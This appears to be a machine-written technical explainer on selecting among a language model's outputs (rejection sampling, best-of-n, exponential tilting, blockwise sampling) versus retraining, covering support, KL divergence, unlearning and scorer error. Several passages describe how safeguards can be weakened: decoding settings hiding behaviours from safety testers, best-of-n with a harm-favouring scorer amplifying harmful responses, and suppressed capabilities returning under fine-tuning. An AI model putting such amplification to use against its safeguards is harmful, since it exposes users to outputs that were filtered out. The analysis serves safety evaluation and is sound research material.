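# Selecting among a language model's outputs versus retraining it: what each can remove, bring out and prevent

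## What selection and training each act on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, draws one, appends it and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text (pretraining), then usually train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse certain requests (post-training). If the model still responds badly, a developer can leave it unchanged and select among its outputs by drawing several responses, scoring them and delivering a good one. Or the developer can retrain the model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes.

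Selection changes which of a model's outputs reach the user without changing its weights. It needs a scorer to rate the outputs, which can be a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings), a classifier, a test suite or a person. The base model, or reference model, is the model that selection or training starts from, even if it has already been through post-training. Selection and training can both keep a bad answer from reaching the user. Whether they have then done the same thing depends on what a model is, which can be defined fairly exactly.

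### A distribution over responses

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, describe a model as a map from an ordered list of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. Applying the map repeatedly gives a distribution over whole responses. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the last of them a stop marker,

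P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half given the tokens before it, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. So it is usually more useful to look at the total probability of a class of responses, such as all correct solutions to a problem. The base model's coverage is the total probability it gives to the outputs one wants.

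A function called the softmax produces the next-token probabilities. The network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and token k gets the probability exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token gets some probability, however small. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) uses the word "dense" for this property. For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens scored 10, 5 and −10, their probabilities would be about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.000000002.

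### Support, and the part of it that matters

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are all positive if the generation rules permit those tokens. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the support therefore includes every finite response the rules permit. For example, the support of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, includes every mathematical proof short enough to fit in its context window. So a behaviour is rarely outside a language model's support, and even when a method cannot take a model beyond its support, that limit rules out almost nothing.

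Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose accessible support instead: the behaviours a model can in practice produce under finite budgets of sampling, search and optimisation. Some behaviours sit in "basins", where ordinary sampling finds them at once. Others lie in "tails" and turn up only in large batches of samples, and others again sit behind "barriers", because the way to them runs through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. (Li and Liu go on to divide post-training into four regimes along these lines.)

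When a task has barriers, the budget has to cover search as well as sampling. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. A complete success then has probability 10⁻²⁰, so no feasible amount of plain sampling is likely to find one. Someone who can check each step before continuing needs about ten tries per step, or two hundred in all.

Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no unique estimator. Wu and colleagues define a measurable version, in which a question is accessible at threshold ε if the probability s that a single response passes a check exceeds ε. The probability that n independent samples include at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in ten thousand, a hundred samples have about a 1% chance of including a success, and ten thousand have about a 63% chance. Finding no successes only limits how large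 s is likely to be. After 8,192 samples without a success, the 95% upper bound on s is still about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly one in 2,700.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) defines a related notion for single steps, "effective support", which covers a partial text and its next token only if the pair has a non-negligible probability when the model actually generates text. Both thresholds are conventions, which seems unavoidable, since a laboratory that samples a million times can routinely get a response that a user who asks five times would be very unlikely to see.

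### Decoding rules that create true zeros

Zero probabilities come from the decoding rule, the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into a choice. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep and give every other token a probability of exactly zero. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) includes these zeros in its formal definition of nucleus sampling. Temperature, the other common setting, makes the distribution sharper or flatter without removing any tokens.

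Truncation can exclude ordinary words. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the prompt "My name". Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 then leaves "is" as the only possible continuation, which makes "My name was" impossible. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia text through five open models and counting the tokens each rule would have excluded. Top-k sampling excluded about 18% of the writers' tokens at k = 10 and about 8% at k = 50, while nucleus sampling excluded about 8% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.95. A model can produce a passage only if the rule allows every token in it, but the exclusions are not independent, so multiplying these per-token rates doesn't give the rate for a whole page.

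Garcés Arias and colleagues conclude that whether an output is reachable depends on both the model and the decoding rule. A safety tester who uses nucleus sampling may therefore never see a behaviour that the weights still make possible, and anyone who can change one setting can bring it back.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution q has moved from another, p:

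KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) · ln[ q(y) / p(y) ].

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example in which a base model has five possible outputs, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. Removing the invalid outputs and rescaling changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. Each valid output's probability doubles, so the divergence of the filtered distribution from the base is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability.

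The order of the arguments matters. The divergence in the other direction, from the filtered distribution to the base, is infinite because the base gives positive probability to outputs that the filter rules out. Dymetman observes that it is also infinite for any other policy with full support, including standard language models. A hard filter gives exactly zero probability to every output the scorer rejects, while a model with softmax weights can only bring that probability close to zero.

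KL divergence is also an average, so it can stay small even when a rare response becomes much more likely. If training raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in ten thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged, the divergence is under 0.0005 nats.

### Three ways to intervene

Bhargava and colleagues divide the ways of controlling a language model into adjusting the input, adjusting the weights and post-processing the output. These correspond to conditioning, weight training and selection if we widen the input category slightly.

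Selection acts on samples from a model's output distribution without changing the model. Selection methods include rejection sampling, best-of-n (which returns the highest-scoring of n outputs) and exponential tilting (which multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalises). Truncated decoding is similar, but it works token by token and uses the model's own probabilities instead of a scorer. None of these methods can return a response that the sampler never draws.

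Conditioning, most familiarly through a prompt, changes the output distribution itself without changing the weights, and its effects can be very large. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested frozen models on pairs of answers, one reckless and one not, with and without a system prompt naming the trait. Naming the trait raised the log-odds of the reckless answer by 4 to 14 nats, which multiplies the odds by between 55 and 1.2 million. On one of the models, OLMo, any one-word prompt had a similar effect, even "thing", so the label's meaning cannot fully explain the result there. Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the most likely next one. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer succeeded for at least 85% of targets among the model's 75 most likely tokens, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made a few of the least likely tokens the most likely.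 That study tested 2023 models and single tokens rather than whole behaviours. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that an output with a low probability under one prompt is improbable in general.

The other form of conditioning is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations while it runs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fits both forms with one Bayesian formula. The log-odds that a model will act out a persona are the sum of a prior term, which steering shifts, and an evidence term, which examples in the prompt add to. The formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five personas. Because the terms add in log-odds, behaviour can change abruptly. In an invented example,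 a persona at log-odds −10 appears about once in 22,000 responses. Prompt examples that add 5 to the log-odds raise the rate to 0.7%, which a tester could still miss, and a steering vector that adds another 8 raises it to 95%.

Weight training changes the map from prompts to distributions. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within a fixed model's reachable set and fine-tuning as a change to that set. The mechanisms are less distinct than this suggests, because the effects of steering and prompting can also be written as parameter changes. One layer of a network computes Wh + b from its input h, and adding a steering vector v with strength m gives Wh + b + mv. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Steering Works* that this is the same as changing the bias b. For prompts, *Learning without training* (2025) computes the weight changes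 that would have the same effect as a given context. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, predictions made with the context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

The remaining distinction is largely practical. A prompt or steering vector works only while someone applies it, and a scorer works only while someone uses it to choose which outputs reach the user. A weight change is copied along with the model, so it is the only one of these that still has an effect when someone runs a copy on their own.

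Training can also resemble selection. *Neural Thickets* (2026) collects the reasons to regard much post-training as reweighting behaviours the pretrained model already had. Penalising KL divergence from the base model keeps the trained model close to it, and a common self-improvement method samples many reasoning traces, picks the good ones and trains on them. We can therefore infer little about which behaviours became possible from the fact that the weights changed.

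### Three things that can differ between two models

*SRFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, treats two models as the same if they assign identical probabilities to every token after every prompt. This strict standard covers both what the models output on the prompts people ordinarily give them and what they would output on other prompts, which are worth distinguishing. It does not cover how fast each model would learn something new.

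In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning changed what a model wrote faster than it changed what the model could still use or quickly relearn. They trained a small transformer of about 34 million parameters on passages that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but a French passage in its context still helped it predict what came next as much as an English passage did. When the researchers put French back into the training data at that point, the model recovered it almost immediately. After a thousand steps or more of English, French context had lost most of its benefit, and relearning French took nearly as long as it took a model trained only on English.

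The slow loss of the underlying representation looks like a side effect of training. In parallel experiments on an artificial grammar, the time needed to suppress a behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if training pushed steadily against the behaviour. The time needed to lose the representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, as expected if the loss came from accumulating random noise. These models were small, and although the pattern held when Turkish replaced French, it appeared only in limited cases in code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

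In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models with matching outputs learn at the same speed. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle. A third network, trained from random weights to match the same oracle outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. So the difference came from what was left in the bilingual model's weights. One could object that the divergence was not exactly zero, so a trace of Korean may have survived in the outputs.

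The objection fails as a general defence, because two models' outputs can also be exactly equal. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) cites rescalings that change how a network trains without changing its function. For example, a single unit might multiply its input by w, pass the result on if it is positive, and multiply by a. It computes the same output for every input with w = 1 and a = 1 as with w = 10 and a = 0.1, so no prompt could tell the two versions apart. But under gradient descent with a small learning rate and an input of 1, the first step moves the second version's output about fifty times as far as the first version's.

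Learning speed can also differ for more ordinary reasons. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They attribute this to its parameters having become more sensitive to any change.

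Selecting outputs with a scorer changes only what the system delivers. It does not change the base model's responses to other prompts or how fast the model learns. Training the weights can change all three, or only the delivered outputs.

### Three jobs

Developers want three things from these methods. First, they want to remove dangerous capabilities, such as practical help with building weapons. Suppression only stops a capability from showing, whereas removal makes it about as hard to regain as to learn from scratch. A relearning test, which fine-tunes the model on the removed subject and times the recovery, is meant to tell the two apart. Second, they want to bring out latent capabilities, which a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting, so that they can use them and learn before release what a determined user could get from the model. This is called elicitation, and it depends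 on how much of the accessible support the tester searches. Third, they want to prevent rare bad behaviours from surviving into a released model. Most tests are too small to catch a response with a probability of one in a million, but a service that answers a billion requests will produce it about a thousand times.

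## How rejection sampling, tilting and best-of-n reweight a model

Selection changes only how often each of the base model's responses reaches the user. Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving response y and q(y) the probability that the user receives it. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, write the outcome of such methods in one line:

q(y) ∝ p(y) · w(y).

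The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we rescale the results to sum to one. The weight w(y) normally rises with the score. Rejection sampling, exponential tilting and best-of-n apply different weights and require different amounts of computation. Since a language model gives almost no response a probability of exactly zero, their effects depend on how large and how small the weights can get.

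### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling needs a prompt, a base model, a scorer and a threshold. The system draws a response and scores it. If the score reaches the threshold, the system delivers the response. Otherwise, it discards the response and draws again. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call this loop "rewind-and-repeat".

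Let a be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single draw passes. The user receives an ordinary draw from the base model, conditional on its having passed, so

q(y) = p(y)/a if y passes, and q(y) = 0 if it fails.

Rejection sampling multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by 1/a, where a is the probability that the model's response is acceptable, so acceptable responses keep their odds relative to one another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. A filter that rejects every response containing a curse produces exactly that system.

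The number of draws varies by request and averages 1/a. If one program in 200 passes a test suite, the system generates an average of 200 programs for each one it delivers. The KL divergence from the base model is exactly ln(1/a), because q(y)/p(y) is 1/a for every output the user can receive. A developer who does not know a can estimate the divergence from the number of draws. If the M-th draw is the first to pass, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals the divergence on average, as Beirami and colleagues prove.

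### Exponential tilting

A threshold treats a response that barely passes like the best response the model has ever given. Exponential tilting uses the size of the reward instead. It is the answer to an optimisation problem, which Korbak and colleagues approach by asking what goes wrong in a simpler one. Suppose a developer looks for the distribution q with the highest average reward and asks for nothing else. The optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Even with a perfect reward, that would be a poor language model, because it could only ever say one thing. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

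J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p).

Here r(y) is the reward, E_q is the average over responses drawn from q, and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. To find the best q, first define the tilted distribution

p\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of p\*:

r(y) = β · ln[ p\*(y) / p(y) ] + β · ln Z.

Substituting this into J, the terms containing p(y) cancel, which leaves

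J(q) = β · ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ p\*).

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p\*. So p\* is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of J is β ln Z.

For two responses y and y′, Z cancels as well:

p\*(y) / p\*(y′) = [ p(y) / p(y′) ] · exp(Δr/β), where Δr = r(y) − r(y′).

A reward gap of Δr therefore multiplies the odds by exp(Δr/β). With β = 0.5, a one-point gap multiplies them by e², or about 7.4. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing because the gaps stay the same, and doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. The tilted distribution approaches the base model as β grows and the collapsed optimum as β shrinks towards zero.

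Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from choosing how to reach it. A developer can approximate p\* either by sampling from a fixed model or by training the weights.

Sampling from p\* directly is hard because Z is a sum over every possible response. A developer who knows the highest possible reward, r_max, can still sample from p\* exactly by drawing responses from the model and accepting each one with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). A response with the highest reward is always accepted, and others are accepted less often. The average number of draws per accepted response is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which becomes very large if β is small and the best responses are rare.

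### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n independent outputs for each request, with n fixed in advance, and delivers the one that scores highest. Each request therefore takes n generations, which can run in parallel, and n scorings. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) reports a variant that finds high-scoring responses with 16 to 32 times less computation.

To find the resulting distribution, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The winner is y when the first of these happens and the second does not, so

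q_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues derive this formula assuming that no two responses tie. If some do, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group, and choosing at random among tied candidates divides that probability among the group's responses in proportion to p(y).

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so changing them without changing their order leaves the output distribution the same. Tilting also depends on the gaps between rewards, so any change in those gaps changes its output distribution.

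The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. For years, papers gave this formula as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that each response is so improbable that a draw's rank is effectively a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and integrating n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1 gives ln n − (n−1)/n. A real response with probability p(y) occupies an interval of ranks of width p(y). Best-of-n cannot favour the upper end of that interval over the lower, since both ends are the same response, so the density is averaged across the interval, which can only reduce the divergence.

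The gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a model has two outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and the scorer prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence stays below ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for every n, because the probability of 1 can at most double, whereas the old formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

The formula is nearly right for long, varied responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is under 0.0002 nats for n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁸. The formula is less accurate for short answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at n of about 20. Published comparisons that relied on the formula made best-of-n seem to change the model more than it did.

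The other common measure is the win rate, the probability that a delivered response scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting one half. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate cannot exceed n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. The comparison involves n + 1 independent draws, n for best-of-n and one for the base model. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins n times in n + 1. Ties lower the win rate, and in the two-output example it never exceeds 75%.

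Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, find that tilting by rank instead of by raw reward gives the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence from the base model. Putting a win rate of 80% into their formulas gives a minimum divergence of about 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 comes close, at 0.636 nats. Rejection sampling reaches the same win rate with a threshold that 40% of responses pass. Its divergence is higher, at 0.916 nats, but it needs only 2.5 draws on average instead of 4. This fits the overall finding of Beirami and colleagues that best-of-n stays closer to the base model while rejection sampling gets more reward from a given amount of computation.

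Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure computation by the number of samples drawn from the base model and prove that best-of-n is optimal for win rate when n is well chosen. Their proof assumes a scorer that mostly ranks typical pairs of responses correctly, so it doesn't cover worse scorers. Earlier theoretical work found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, a measure Sriraman and Block consider artificial when people only ever compare pairs of answers.

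### How much each method can amplify a response

Each method has a ceiling on the ratio q(y)/p(y). For rejection sampling it is 1/a, and every accepted response reaches it. For best-of-n, factorising the distribution gives

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ = [F(y) − F⁻(y)] · [F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(y)ⁿ⁻²F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹].

The first bracket is p(y), and the second has n terms, none greater than one. So best-of-n returns a response with at most n times its base probability. For tilting, Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. Tilting therefore multiplies a response's base probability by at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_max is the highest reward.

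Rejection sampling and best-of-n have ceilings for the same reason. A response can reach the user only if the sampler draws it, and the expected number of times it is drawn is p(y) multiplied by the average number of draws. So any method that delivers one of its own complete samples can amplify a response by at most the average number of draws it makes, however good the scorer is. Tilting's formula shows no such limit because it describes a target distribution and not a procedure for sampling from it. The exact sampler described above reaches the limit, since it amplifies the top-scoring responses by exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is exactly the average number of draws it needs.

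Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n can break a model's safeguards if the scorer favors harmful responses. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who draws 100 responses and keeps the most harmful can raise a response's probability from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand.

The methods differ much more in how far they can lower a response's probability than in how far they can raise it. Rejection sampling can reduce it to zero. Tilting can divide it by at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β). Best-of-n turns the worst response's probability p into pⁿ, which is tiny if p is small but barely lower than p if p is close to one.

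### Three kinds of answer and a correct scorer

Suppose a base model, on some prompt, gives a plain answer with probability 0.90, an excellent one with probability 0.09 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. The scorer makes no mistakes and assigns these answers rewards of 0, 1 and −2, respectively.

Rejecting the harmful answers and rescaling by 1/0.99 gives probabilities of 0.909 for plain answers, 0.091 for excellent ones and exactly zero for harmful ones. Tilting at β = 0.5 uses the weights e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, in the same order. Multiplying each weight by its base probability gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.00018, and dividing these by their sum, 1.565, gives the tilted distribution. Best-of-4 selects a harmful answer only if all four draws are harmful, which has probability 0.01⁴. It selects a plain answer with probability 0.91⁴ − 0.01⁴ and an excellent one with probability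 1 − 0.91⁴.

| Method | Plain | Excellent | Harmful | Average draws | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Reject harmful answers | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Tilting, β = 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.0001 | 4.7 (exact sampler) | 0.40 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 0.21 |

Rejection removes the harm with few extra draws and little divergence from the original model, but it barely improves quality because the threshold lies below the plain answers. Raising it so that only excellent answers pass would require 11 draws on average and increase the divergence to 2.4 nats. Tilting gives the largest share of excellent answers of the methods in the table, but leaves over ten thousand times as much harm as best-of-4. The old divergence formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, three times the true figure, because three classes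 of answer produce many ties.

How much harm tilting leaves depends on the reward the scorer gives harmful answers. With a reward of −10 instead of −2, the harmful share falls to about 10⁻¹¹. With −0.1 it is 0.5%, half the base rate, even though the scorer still ranks harmful answers last. Best-of-4 gives 10⁻⁸ in all these cases.

Only rejection sampling reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero here, and only if the scorer catches every harmful answer and the system never delivers an answer that failed. The second condition is easy to break, because rejection sampling can take any number of draws and a real service has a time limit. If the service stops after at most k draws and delivers the last one even if it failed, it delivers a harmful answer with probability 0.01ᵏ, the same as for best-of-k. It has to refuse or return a fixed message instead.

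Best-of-n can reduce a harmful answer's probability to zero if the developer adds a rule that withholds the winner when its score is too low, which makes it rejection sampling with a limit of n draws. Tilting can do so only if the harmful answer has a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to a hard filter. The exponential of a finite reward is never zero. This partly follows from using KL divergence as the penalty. Hsu and colleagues describe a method that uses the chi-squared divergence instead. Its weights are linear in the reward and cut off at zero, so it can exclude a response completely.

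The figure of 10⁻⁸ also assumes that each candidate has a 1% chance of being harmful on this particular prompt. If the model is harmless on 99% of prompts and always harmful on the rest, its overall rate of harm is still 1%, but best-of-4 does not lower it, because all four candidates are harmful on the bad prompts. Rejection sampling would reject every candidate on those prompts, which at least gives the service a reason to refuse.

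### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n sampling combines best-of-n with tilting. It draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/β), where r_i is the candidate's score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses how close this comes to the tilted distribution. When β is close to zero, the method nearly always picks the highest-scoring candidate, as ordinary best-of-n does. When β is very large, all candidates are almost equally likely to be picked, so the output is close to the base model's. If β stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution converges to the tilted distribution.

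In the three-answer example, soft best-of-4 at β = 0.5 gives the answers probabilities of about 0.768, 0.232 and 0.0002. It improves on the base model less than the full tilt does, because the four candidates often include no excellent answer.

The soft best-of-n output can converge slowly to the tilted target. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper shows that the divergence between them is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. Lowering this bound to 0.01 nats takes about 140 candidates at β = 0.5 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. No rate faster than 1/n holds in general.

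Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence from the base model instead. With rewards again between 0 and 1, it is at most

ln[ n / (1 + (n−1) · exp(−1/β)) ].

For small n this is close to ln n, the logarithm of the best-of-n ceiling, and for large n it approaches 1/β, the logarithm of the tilting ceiling. Adding candidates therefore eventually has almost no further effect on the output distribution, and β sets the limit.

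A recent extension, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), also raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which makes the model more or less confident, and combines scores from several models. The researchers tested four small language models on school mathematics problems. One model generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored each candidate by the probability they assigned to it. The researchers fitted the weights for combining these scores on 200 problems with known answers. The combination mostly beat best-of-n with any single scorer, but it helped little when the candidates came from the strongest model, which was right 81.5% of the time unaided. This may be because correct answers are scarce on the problems that model still gets wrong, and no weighting can favour a correct answer that isn't among the candidates.

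### Selecting piece by piece

The methods so far score complete responses. Blockwise best-of-n instead draws n continuations of, say, 30 tokens, keeps the best, draws n continuations of that, and repeats until the response is complete. Selection can make each block up to n times as likely, so a response of K blocks can become up to nᴷ times as likely.

In the earlier task of twenty steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, sampling whole responses succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the system instead draws 50 candidates at every step and a scorer selects a correct one whenever there is one, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995, and the whole task with probability about 0.90. This takes 1,000 short continuations. The number of draws still limits the amplification at each step, but the amplification factors multiply across steps.

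*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds the same contrast in a simplified model where tokens are independent and a text's reward is the average over its tokens. Long texts almost always score close to the mean. For 1,000 tokens, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6 by choosing among whole texts takes at least several hundred million samples. Choosing between two candidates at each token raises the average to about 0.75. The paper notes that real text has neither independent tokens nor additive rewards, so these figures illustrate the effect of length but do not predict the savings for an actual model.

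Selecting block by block gives more control but increases the divergence, which Beirami and colleagues bound by the expected number of blocks multiplied by (ln n − (n−1)/n). They also report that blockwise selection, using an n ten times smaller, generally matches the reward and divergence of ordinary best-of-n.

Unfinished text is hard to score because a good opening is one from which the base model is likely to reach a good ending, and a scorer for complete answers may be unable to estimate that likelihood. Picking the highest-scoring block each time also targets a different distribution from the tilted one. Sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical technique, can correct for this. It maintains many partial responses at once and occasionally resamples them at random according to their weights, which tends to duplicate promising ones and drop poor ones. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) derives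 weights for blocks of any size that keep the target a single distribution over complete responses. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) instead use a sampler whose output for each prompt converges to the optimal tilted distribution as computation increases.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply sequential Monte Carlo to agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. The method only requires calling the base model, so it works with commercial models whose weights are secret. They collect trial runs and train a small separate network to predict the remaining reward from the situation at any step. Then they run several copies of the agent in parallel and use the predictions to decide which runs to drop and which to duplicate. In tests on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method consistently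 beat prompting alone. With enough parallel runs, it also beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights.

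## What a mistaken scorer does to selection

The three-answer example assumed a scorer that makes no mistakes. Real scorers sometimes give a bad answer a high score, and selection then makes that answer more common.

### Harm that scores like excellence

The plain, excellent and harmful answers still have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but the scorer now catches only nine tenths of the harmful ones. Harmful answers with a total probability of 0.009 still get a reward of −2, while the remaining 0.001 get a reward of 1, the same as an excellent answer. The missed answers might be fluent, confident medical advice that includes a dangerous dose.

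A filter that rejects only the harm it catches divides every other probability by 0.991, so the probability of missed harm stays near 0.001. A stricter filter that accepts only top-scored answers passes 0.091 of all draws, so missed harm makes up 0.001/0.091, or about 0.011, of what it delivers. Best-of-4 delivers a top-scored answer with probability 1 − 0.909⁴, or about 0.317, and one in 91 of those answers is missed harm, so the probability of delivering missed harm is about 0.0035. Tilting at β = 0.5 multiplies the probability of missed harm by e² and then divides it by the new total of 1.573, which gives about 0.0047.

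| Method | Plain | Excellent | Caught harm | Missed harm | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| Reject caught harm | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Accept only top scores | 0 | 0.989 | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.683 | 0.314 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Tilting, β = 0.5 | 0.572 | 0.423 | 0.0001 | 0.0047 | 0.0048 |

The strict filter removes every harmful answer that the scorer detects, yet results in slightly more harm than no filter. Best-of-4 and tilting cut total harm by at least half, but they more than triple the harm that the scorer misses. Anyone who monitors the service with the same scorer will see almost no harm with any of these methods.

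Weighting the scores differently doesn't help. All these methods give equal weight to answers with equal scores, so a method that makes excellent answers k times as common does the same to harmful answers the scorer missed, and the ratio between them stays at 90 to 1. Only further information can separate them, such as scores from a second scorer that makes different mistakes. The mild filter does well because it raises no answer's probability by more than 1%, at least while nobody also trains the model against the same detector.

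The result is worse if the scorer rates the harmful answers it misses above the excellent ones, because best-of-n then delivers one whenever any appear among the candidates. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.4% for n = 4, about 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

### The coverage coefficient and a limit on every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much quality a selection method must lose to scorer error. Their answer depends on how often the base model produces the responses one wants. Let t(y) be a target distribution, such as one that always gives an excellent answer. Its coverage coefficient is

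C = Σ_y t(y) · [ t(y) / p(y) ].

The coverage coefficient C is how many times more likely a response is under the target than under the base model, averaged over responses drawn from the target. A high C means poor coverage. If the target is the base model restricted to a class of responses with probability a, then C = 1/a. For the excellent answers above, C is 1/0.09, or about 11.

They measure scorer error by its mean square on the base model's own responses:

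ε² = Σ_y p(y) · Δ(y)², where Δ(y) is the gap between the score and the true reward.

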